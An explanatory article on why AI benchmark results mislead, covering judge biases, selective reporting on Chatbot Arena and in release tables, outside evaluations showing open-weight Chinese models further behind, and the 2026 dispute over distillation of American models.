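Model judges can also favor their own text when they mark a single answer against a list of criteria, according to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, one small Gemma model overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points, while Llama models showed no strong preference for theirs. The bias was lower for criteria that were easier to verify, such as whether an answer followed instructions.

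Older biases can also return when developers switch to cheaper judges. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing text. A typical 2026 language model judge costs 37 times as much to run. All eight showed position bias, and rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone reduced a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Telling judges that most people preferred the worse answer changed 6% of verdicts by Qwen3.8-27B, beyond those that changed by chance, and 26% and 27% of verdicts by two typed decision models built from it.

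## How selection raises scores on leaderboards and in release tables

A score can mislead even when the questions are new and the judge is fair. If a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best result, part of that result is probably luck. Researchers look for this selective reporting by comparing the versions developers tested with the results they published.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

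Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, shows visitors the names of the two competing models only after they vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four voting options: the first model, the second model, a tie, or "both are bad".

A plain win rate would flatter a model that had faced weak opponents. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that the site corrects for this by estimating strengths with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. On the site's scale, where R is a model's rating,

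**P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) ÷ 400))**

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. A model with a 20-point lead wins 53% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64%. The site's software finds the ratings that make the actual votes most likely. Shared opponents make it possible to compare two models that were never matched against each other.

The standard error of a rating is how far chance alone typically moves it from the model's true level. If a model faces opponents of equal, known strength and nobody votes for a tie, the standard error is about 347 ÷ √n points after n votes, or 10 points after 1,200 votes and 6 after 3,000.

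In 2024, Arena calculated a model's rank as one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lay entirely above its own. A new model with few votes has a wide interval, so this rule could give it a better rank than its rating justified. Arena now ranks models by rating alone and shows the range of ranks that the intervals allow.

### The best of 27 equal models

Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good versions of a model. Their ratings will still differ by chance, and the developer publishes the highest. The table shows how far, on average, the highest rating will exceed the true level.

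| Versions tested | Excess, in standard errors | Excess if the standard error is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

With 27 versions, the published model looks about 20 points better than it is. Most of this excess comes from the first few versions. More votes reduce it, to about 13 points with 3,000 votes for each version.

Real versions usually differ in quality, so the best score combines luck with a real advantage. If true ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points and chance errors have one of 10, the measured ratings have a standard deviation of √(15² + 10²), or about 18, and the best of 27 will measure about 36 points above the average. The real share of that lead is 15² ÷ (15² + 10²), or 69%, so voters like the chosen version about 25 points more than the average one, and the other 11 points of its published lead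 are luck.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how common this was. Several of them work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard. They combined records of about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find unreleased models, they collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them.

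"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributes 27 private models on Chatbot Arena to Meta, 10 to Google, and none to academic labs. The Decoder reports 7 for Amazon. The site's separate leaderboard for images had another 16 from Meta. These counts are estimates, because a model can misidentify the company that made it.

The records are good evidence that a few companies tested many versions and that the public saw few of the results. They don't include the private scores, so outsiders can't calculate how much Meta gained. They also can't show why a company ran the tests, since developers normally finish with several candidate models and have to choose one.

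To measure the effect directly, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling the site's operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The confidence intervals were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10, so a 17-point gap could easily arise by chance. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* makes this point and says the test gives no evidence that the copies' rankings would differ. Still, a developer allowed to publish only the higher score would have ranked four places above where the lower score put the same model.

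The team also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is about twice its standard error, so some of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

### How large the gain could be

The two sides disagreed most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' paper gives conflicting figures from a simulation. A summary in the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while the main text reports about 50 points from 20 versions. By the calculation above, measured ratings would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 points to produce the second.

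The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the result depends on the spread the researchers chose and that the researchers confused luck with real differences between versions. When the operators simulated equally good versions, the best of 50 gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes. This figure is believable, since the simple formula gives 14. They add that this lucky gain disappears as new votes arrive.

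That answers the concern about luck well. The operators' further argument, that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their best model, is less convincing. A developer with 27 private tests can pick the version that Arena's voters like most, while a developer with one entry has to guess. The first developer's lead may reflect better knowledge of the voters as well as a better model.

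### Who gets the votes, and what they are worth

Battles also give developers data. A company that serves its own model to the site sees every prompt the model receives. If another company hosts the model, its developer often has to rely on public data or request a 20% sample. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of a day's battles, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for the start-up Reka.

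LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9% of the total and that the researchers had counted only 8.8%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, whose developers release more than the weights. With open-weight models included, the researchers' figure is 38.6%, close to LMArena's. LMArena also said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. This would favour large companies even if LMArena did not intend it to.

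To test whether the data helps, the Cohere team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of the same size. They then used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Arena-Hard, a benchmark whose requests come from the site.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
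| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score stayed roughly flat. This resembles the Berkeley result, in which copies of ChatGPT pleased raters without improving on benchmarks. But the model may have improved at open-ended tasks that MMLU doesn't cover.

The operators objected that Arena-Hard uses a model judge and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show a gain on Chatbot Arena itself. The objection is fair, because Arena-Hard's rankings closely match the site's for ordinary models but might not for a model trained on Arena data, especially if the training taught it a style that GPT-4o rates highly. Training on one month's prompts should still help somewhat with the next month's, since 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

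The site's decisions about which models to retire can also affect ratings. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing, though the operators had officially retired only 47. Comparing models through shared opponents works best when the prompts stay similar, but the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A multilingual model retired early would have a rating based mostly on English prompts. In the team's simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through such a shift changed the order of the rest. The simulation does not show that retirements changed the real leaderboard.

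### What the operators changed

LMArena denied favouring anyone. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Large companies could still have benefited most from the policy, since they develop more models.

The operators then changed several rules. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in July 2025 they began giving less weight to battles involving models that appear often. In September 2025 they began labeling models tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. They now also publish a list of retired models. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wanted a rating before release had to confirm in writing that the tested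 model was the one it would release.

Singh and colleagues asked for two stronger rules. Arena would publish every score, including those of withdrawn versions, and limit each company to a fixed number of private tests, such as three at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, includes neither rule. Developers may still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a model. Arena also shares conversations from these tests with developers to help them improve their models. The new label deals with luck, but developers can still choose the version that Arena's voters like best.

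### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, in April 2025. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes a launch announcement that cites an LMArena rating of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, but the model people could download was a different version.

Days later, the leaderboard's operators said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the ranked version to appeal to human voters. They also published more than 2,000 of the ranked version's battles. The Decoder (2025) reported that its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and often included emoticons. LMSYS had introduced its adjustment for length and formatting the year before, but the main ranking still did not apply it.

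Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the downloadable version came 32nd when the operators added it, below GPT-4o and other models that had been out for months. Luck can't plausibly explain a fall of 30 places. In Cohere's test, nine models were within 38 points of each other, and at that density 30 places would be worth roughly 125 points. This is only a rough estimate because the spacing varies along the leaderboard, but it is several times the 20 points that the best of 27 equal models would gain by luck. Voters did prefer the experimental version, but its rating was misleading because it was a poor guide to the model people could use.

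Meta's spokesperson told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants", according to a copy of the story on The Verge Today. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the leaderboard's rules didn't forbid customized models and that Meta had labelled the entry experimental. But readers couldn't tell from the label that the result didn't apply to the public version.

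The rankings can't show whether Meta meant to mislead anyone, but better evidence came in January 2026 from Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him telling the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun wasn't neutral, since he was leaving the company and, as The Decoder reports, criticized much else about its AI work. But his account fits what the operators had found.

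### Small tests in release tables

A developer has even more choices in a release table. Suppose two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks. By chance, each will probably win about ten. If one developer publishes only those its model won, every number in the table will be correct, but the model will look better at everything.

Small tests make such accidental wins common. If a model has a probability p of solving each of n questions, the standard error of its score is

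**√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

If a model solves half of AIME's 30 problems, the standard error of its score is √(0.25 ÷ 30), or about 9 percentage points, so the score is compatible with a true level from about 32% to 68%. With 500 problems, the standard error would be about 2 points.

This formula covers chance in both the choice of test problems and the outcome of a single run. Scores usually vary less when a model is rerun on the same 30 problems, because it solves some of them every time and others never. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) changed only the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, and found that single runs of one model on AIME 2024 could differ by up to 15 points.

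The smallest model DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs averaged 28.7 over ten runs on 30 problems, with a standard deviation of 4.8. Averaging ten runs reduces the error from rerunning to about 1.5 points, but it doesn't reduce the error from having so few problems. A developer who published only the best of ten runs would report about 36. DeepScaleR, which other researchers made by improving the same model with reinforcement learning, averaged 37.0, so one lucky run of the original model could look almost as good as a real improvement.

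Hochlehnert and colleagues retested many published models under the same conditions. These are some of their averages, before and after further training:

| Model and training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2, reinforcement learning | 28.7 → 31.3 | 22.3 → 22.7 |
| DeepScaleR, reinforcement learning | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 |
| Oat-Zero-7B, reinforcement learning | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 |
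| OpenThinker-7B, copying R1's reasoning traces | 12.3 → 30.5 | 7.3 → 26.0 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several maths tests, but the retest found no significant gain. Oat-Zero improved only on the older competition, which suggests that its training suited those particular problems. Wu and colleagues found that its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could complete some AIME 2024 problems from memory. OpenThinker, which was trained to imitate a reasoning model, made large gains that were about the same on the new problems as on the old ones, whereas several smaller gains claimed for other models disappeared in the retest.

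### Settings, tools and rivals

Hochlehnert and colleagues also varied how they ran the models. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, shifted scores by up to 15 points, and top-p, another sampling setting, shifted them by up to 8. Running one model on different computer clusters changed its AIME score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds. Cutting off long answers lowered scores, as did leaving out the chat template that an instruction-tuned model is trained with.

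A developer that tunes these settings for its own model but tests rival models on their defaults can create a lead without reporting a false number. The team recommends finding the best settings for each model separately. This is fairer to rivals, but a developer that tries eleven temperatures on the test itself and keeps the best repeats the best-of-many problem on a smaller scale. Tuning on separate problems avoids this problem.

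With more recent models, testers can also choose how long the model reasons and which tools it uses. In 2026 Arena's coding leaderboard listed one entry as GPT-5.5 at "xhigh" effort in the "codex-harness". A harness, or scaffold, is the software that gives a model tools and returns the results to it. Such a score measures the model, effort setting and harness together. If a table compares one model in a well-designed harness with another that has no tools, readers can't tell how much of the lead comes from the model.

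In September 2025, MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, and the company G42 launched K2 Think, a reasoning system. They said that with only 32 billion parameters it outperformed leading reasoning models 20 times as large (MBZUAI, 2025). Researchers at ETH Zurich soon objected that some of the test problems were in its training data. They also said the comparison understated its rivals' performance, for example by running OpenAI's gpt-oss at medium reasoning effort when a higher setting was available.

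These two faults add up, since one raises a model's own score and the other lowers its rival's. If leaked problems add four points to the model's score and a weak setting lowers the rival's by five, a model that is really six points behind will appear three points ahead. But finding test problems in the training data doesn't show how many points they added, and K2 Think could be a strong model for its size even if the original comparison was unfair. Running the rivals again at their best settings, on problems newer than any of the models, would test the claim properly.

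The developers don't seem to have answered the critique directly. In January 2026 they released K2 Think V2, and Pulse 2.0's *MBZUAI, G42, And Cerebras Release K2 Think V2, An Open Reasoning System* reports that they said they had removed benchmark material from its training data. But V2 is a different model, with 70 billion parameters and, according to MBZUAI (2026), the university's own new base model. Removing benchmark material from V2's data doesn't show how well the first version would have scored without the leaked problems, or how its rivals would have scored at full effort.

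## Outside evaluators' results and the dispute over distillation

Outside evaluators run the models themselves, so developers do not choose the benchmarks, settings or rival models. In 2026 these evaluators mostly found that open-weight models, the best of which were Chinese, were further behind the leading American models than the developers' tables suggested. Over the same months, American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of building their models partly by copying American ones. That accusation needs its own evidence, because a model's disappointing results do not show that it was copied.

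### Two months behind, or eight

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026. Its technical report showed the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) then ran its own tests and reported that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

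CAISI used nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and maths. It committed to the set in advance, so it could not drop tests on which V4 Pro did well. It describes two as held out and uncontaminated. In PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract puzzles, has a semi-private part that a few outside companies may have seen.

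The gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the day before V4 Pro came out, varied widely between tests. On GPQA Diamond, which is public, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on GPQA, a public test, and by 34 on PortBench, a private one. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems that V4 Pro's ability was tied to familiar questions, because much of it comes from the ceiling at 100%. A model that scores 90% can't trail by more than 10 points. V4 Pro failed about two and a half times as often as GPT-5.5 on both tests (10% against 4% on GPQA, and 56% against 22% on PortBench).

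### What a 460-point lead means

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams in which both the students' ability and the questions' difficulty are unknown. Each model i has a capability θ, each task j has a difficulty δ, and

**P(model i solves task j) = logistic(θᵢ − δⱼ)**

When a model's capability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. CAISI used software to estimate the capabilities and difficulties that best explained the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving each of the five subjects equal weight.

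CAISI then put the capabilities on a more readable scale, where V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of about 28. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points therefore multiplies the odds by

**3^(460 ÷ 200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5**

A later CAISI report describes the scale as a tenfold increase for every 400 points, which would make the figure about 14, a difference due only to rounding.

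Odds of 12 to 1 do not mean that GPT-5.5 solves 12 times as many tasks as V4 Pro. Suppose half of a test is easy and half is hard, and V4 Pro solves 90% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones, for an average of 50%. Multiplying its odds of solving each task by 12.5 gives GPT-5.5 99% on the easy tasks and 58% on the hard ones, an average of 79%. That 29-point lead is close to what CAISI measured on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

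The formula assumes that a more capable model is better at everything by the same factor, and V4 Pro doesn't fit that assumption well. It beat Opus 4.6 on all three maths tests and on FrontierScience, a set of expert science problems, but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Giving maths and science more weight would have narrowed the gap between the two models. The eight-month lag is an average over the subjects CAISI chose, so someone who only needs a model for maths could reasonably ignore it.

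### GLM-5.2 repeats most of the pattern

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released the open-weight GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and placed its coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. That overall rating can't refute Z.ai's claim about coding. GLM-5.2's PortBench score is more direct evidence against the claim, because it was well below that of Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai named.

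These are some of the scores from CAISI's two evaluations, in percent:

| Benchmark | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software) | private | 44 | 42 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | semi-private | 46 | not reported | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | public | 32 | 39 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | public | 74 | 75 | 79 | 81 |
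| FrontierScience | public | 74 | 75 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | public | 90 | 91 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | public | 97 | 99 | 92 | 100 |

The two software tests support the idea that public scores overstate the ability of open-weight models. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks have circulated for years, and by 34 on PortBench. But the hacking test is also public, and V4 Pro trailed by 39 points there, the largest gap in the table, though CAISI estimated its score from a subset of the tasks. Test secrecy therefore can't be the only reason these models look weak.

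GPQA also no longer separates strong models, since nearly every leading model now ties on it. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, but Opus 4.8 led by 19 points on PortBench. A developer can therefore truthfully report a tie on GPQA even when its model trails well behind on another test.

### Public and private tests compared

A broader analysis in May 2026 compared open-weight and proprietary models on 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. For each benchmark, the analysts set a series of score thresholds, usually five points apart, and counted the months between the first proprietary model crossing each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, so each counted as a gap of 4.3 months.

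They estimated from about 110 such crossings that the best open-weight models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Both gaps were smallest around the release of R1 and have grown since.

This method measures the age of the proprietary models that today's open-weight models can match. Estimating how long open-weight models will take to match today's best proprietary models requires a forecast, and the answer could be quite different if progress speeds up or slows down.

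The research group Epoch AI found a smaller gap, which averaged four months over the period from January to late May 2026. It combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a method similar to CAISI's. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. This standard is generous because a model can count as having caught up while its estimated score is still lower. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

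Epoch AI's estimate of four months is close to the figure for public tests, which makes sense because a model needs enough public benchmark scores to get an index score. Epoch AI warns that the estimate may be too low, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best models. Its data had no index score for V4 Pro, so its average doesn't contradict CAISI's result for that model.

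### One model, several lags

The choice of index matters more than any of the margins of error. The company Artificial Analysis publishes a popular index built from about ten tests. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb uses its scores to put V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind the first proprietary model to reach the same level, which is about what DeepSeek's own table implied.

Verdicts varied most on Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, which covers the parts of a website that users see. On the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's own table, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent,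 and none tested cybersecurity or the ability to handle very long texts.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested only hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers short tasks and long simulated attacks on a company network. The table lists AISI's results alongside the other estimates, in months behind the proprietary frontier. The AISI and CAISI figures for GLM-5.2 are based on the release dates of the models it matched.

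| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | | | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| CAISI, five subjects | 8 | 6 | |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 | 4 | |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | more than 7 | just under 7 | |

Agent tasks and fairly short coding problems make up more than half of the Artificial Analysis index. scaling01 argues that this makes the index a reasonable guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general ability. The index is also very visible, so developers have a reason to train for what it measures.

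The preliminary Epoch figure that scaling01 calculated for K3 was 155.5, compared with 160 for Fable 5. It was based on a handful of benchmarks, some with scores that Moonshot had reported itself. A later comparison gives K3 158 and Fable 5 163, which leaves the gap at about five points.

K3 was clearly behind on cybersecurity. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models reached 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI caution that their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability comes from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's own cyber index and also finds a lag in a later Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, so the weakness isn't limited to Moonshot's models or to government tests.

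### Why private tests show a larger gap

There is little direct evidence that leaked questions raised DeepSeek's scores, although they are an obvious possible explanation because they raise scores on public tests but not on private ones. The search that exposed the leaks in Baidu's ERNIE cast doubt on only 1.5 points of the average score of V4 Flash, a smaller model from the same release as V4 Pro. That search could have missed reworded questions, but it gives no reason to think that copied questions explain most of V4 Pro's six extra months.

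Practice on similar tasks is a better candidate. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, writes in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) that the leading American companies pay very large sums for new training environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and automatic checks. Companies that follow them, often Chinese, later buy similar environments at a steep discount. He expects Chinese developers to keep up on any benchmark for which someone can build such an environment. This practice may improve a model's performance on that kind of work without helping it on something unusual like PortBench.

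Lambert also thinks the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than their American rivals do, because they want to appear close behind. He calls it naive to dismiss their models for that. He finds the models strong in use but less robust, for example on tasks with very long texts.

The private tests also measure different skills. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the public group is mostly school and competition maths, multiple-choice knowledge and coding, while the private group includes research mathematics, abstract puzzles, trick questions and long software tasks. All three benchmarks in the "reasoning" category were private, so nobody can tell from these data whether open-weight models struggled with them because they were secret or because they tested reasoning. CAISI's public hacking test suggests that the second explanation accounts for at least part of the gap.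 A cleaner experiment would be to split a new benchmark at random, publish one half, and check a year later whether open-weight models had gained more than proprietary ones on that half.

Some of the difference may come from how people run the tests. Several of the public benchmarks in the analysis rely on scores that developers reported or submitted themselves, under settings they chose. This would make the public gap look smaller even if no model had trained on anything improper. Owners of private tests often run a Chinese developer's model through another company that hosts it, to avoid sending their questions to the developer's servers. Bugs at the hosting company can lower the model's scores unnoticed.

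CAISI ran V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own rented machines with the developers' recommended settings, and checked the setup by reproducing the developers' GPQA results. This largely rules out a badly broken installation, but gives less assurance about long agent tasks, where more can go wrong. Settings also affect scores. GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5% to 10% lower without a special prompt that Z.ai supplied, a drop as large as GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro on GPQA.

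A private test can favour proprietary models too. Evaluators usually have to send their questions to the company that runs the model. The analysts note that proprietary developers may have had some exposure to ARC-AGI, and that OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. If that raised their scores, it also inflated the gap measured on private tests.

Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, so it doesn't get the public scrutiny that exposed the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Readers have to trust CAISI, which isn't a disinterested party. NIST, the standards agency that houses it, describes CAISI as part of its effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". The best reply is that others reached similar conclusions. AISI and CAISI both found GLM-5.2's hacking skills comparable to those of Opus 4.6, a model about four months older, although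 the two institutes work together. Committing to the tests in advance also helps, though an evaluator can still commit to a set that it expects to suit one side.

### The accusations

A gap between public and private scores is not enough to show distillation, because a developer could produce one by training its model heavily for public tests without ever seeing another company's outputs. Copying a rival across a wide range of tasks might also leave no such gap. Showing that a model was copied therefore requires other evidence, and so far most of it has come from the companies that say their models were copied.

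In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of large campaigns to extract the abilities of its Claude models, in breach of its terms. According to Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic said the companies had targeted reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, and that DeepSeek had also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. In June it also accused Alibaba, attributing to it 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks that spring.

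The US government then made similar accusations. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation.

Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. They were right that it is standard. Anthropic itself calls distillation legitimate and says that developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. But the officials didn't address the complaint, which is about taking a competitor's outputs without permission. Reuters' sources also disagreed about distillation's effect. An unnamed US official said that Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two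 people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

No one outside Anthropic has checked its counts. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American policy group that takes the threat seriously, labels them as allegations by the provider. Even if every figure is correct, the number of exchanges shows how much text a company collected but very little about how that text affected its models.

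Some Chinese models have also introduced themselves as Claude. Lambert thinks this comes from training on Claude's outputs, since a model learns the phrases that recur in its data. The behavior is decent evidence that their training data included some of Claude's text. But a model could pick up the name from a small amount of data, so the behavior doesn't show how much ability the model gained from that text.

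### The case that distillation mostly gives a head start

Lambert estimated that the February figures represent roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens of training text, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, with most of it MiniMax's. Olmo 3's supervised dataset had about 20 billion tokens, so he accepts that this much text could meaningfully improve a model. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible for V4.

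That last judgement relies on volume, which is an unreliable guide. Muennighoff and colleagues nearly doubled a model's AIME score with 1,000 reasoning traces. But their model had not yet learned to reason at length, while DeepSeek's models had been doing so for over a year. A small dataset is most likely to matter when it introduces something the student model can't yet do.

This is close to Lambert's own account. In a later piece, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he says that developers mainly use a teacher's outputs early in post-training, to give the model its first examples of a new kind of task. One example is a hard physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. The developer then still has to generate and filter more data and put the model through extensive reinforcement learning. Lambert argues that distillation mattered more when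 supervised training supplied most of the gain over the base model, and that its importance has been falling.

Beren Millidge, a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs, made a similar argument in June 2026. He calls distilled data a "cold start" and thinks the large gains come from reinforcement learning with automatic checks, in which the model has to learn from its own attempts. He argues that another company's text is unhelpful at that stage because it shows solutions that the model would not have written. In his view, the limit on progress there is engineering, such as building varied tasks that the model can't cheat on and checkers that don't make mistakes.

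Millidge's best evidence is DeepSeek's 2025 experiment in which a base model learned long mathematical reasoning from reinforcement learning alone. It shows that a developer can do without a teacher model's traces, at least in maths. He adds that if a model rarely succeeds, its developer can collect its few good attempts, train on those and repeat, though this takes extra computing power. Chinese companies could also pay experts in China to write solutions, as American companies now pay experts, but they use other models' outputs because that is cheaper.

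Release dates are another reason to doubt that copying the newest American models explains much. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, days before GLM-5.2 and about five weeks before Kimi K3, so Lambert thinks it probably had no effect on either. He also points out that the strongest teacher often isn't the best one, as Guha and colleagues found. A developer cut off from Claude might therefore do about as well with an open-weight teacher.

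Saying that reinforcement learning provides most of the gain doesn't settle how much the head start from distillation was worth, because each stage can depend on the other. Suppose a model scores 10 on some new kind of task. Training on a teacher's outputs alone would bring it to 20, reinforcement learning alone would bring it to 30, and doing both would bring it to 60. Distillation then adds 10 points by itself but 30 when combined with reinforcement learning. If the model almost never succeeds without examples, reinforcement learning has little to reward, and a small dataset can make the difference between slow and fast progress. Millidge says that this is rarely the real bottleneck, and his experience is some evidence for that, but he gives no measurements.

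### The case that it matters more

The strongest argument on the other side starts from the gap in spending on computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) combined. Companies with so little computing power should be much more than a few months behind, unless they use it more efficiently.

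Good ideas alone probably can't make up the difference, because the richer companies have ideas too and can borrow from published Chinese work. Distillation, however, mainly helps whoever is behind. The essay's rough guess is that it reduces a tenfold disadvantage severalfold but doesn't remove it.

The essay calls the evidence for that guess "patchy". It looks at how much ordinary training the Qwen models distilled from R1 would have needed to reach the same scores without a teacher. The saving was several-fold on GPQA and far larger on MATH, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the choice of test. Olmo 3 beat comparable open models with about a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so sixfold is an upper limit on the saving from distillation. The essay also cites human voters, who preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about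 56% of the time. As with the ChatGPT copies in 2023, close votes can hide a larger difference in ability.

The essay supports part of the sceptics' case. It cautions that distilled models may do better on the benchmarks their developers had in mind than on other work, and that OpenAI's small models often do worse when a task needs a lot of factual knowledge. If the same is true of Chinese models, distillation could help explain both their high public scores and their weaker private ones. Practice and leakage are also possible causes, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between the three.

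The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that K3's weak hacking results support the accusations of distillation. The results are consistent with distillation, but a model trained mostly by reinforcement learning on coding and web design would be just as uneven. Moonshot's table also contained no cybersecurity tests, so the company may have cared less about the subject.

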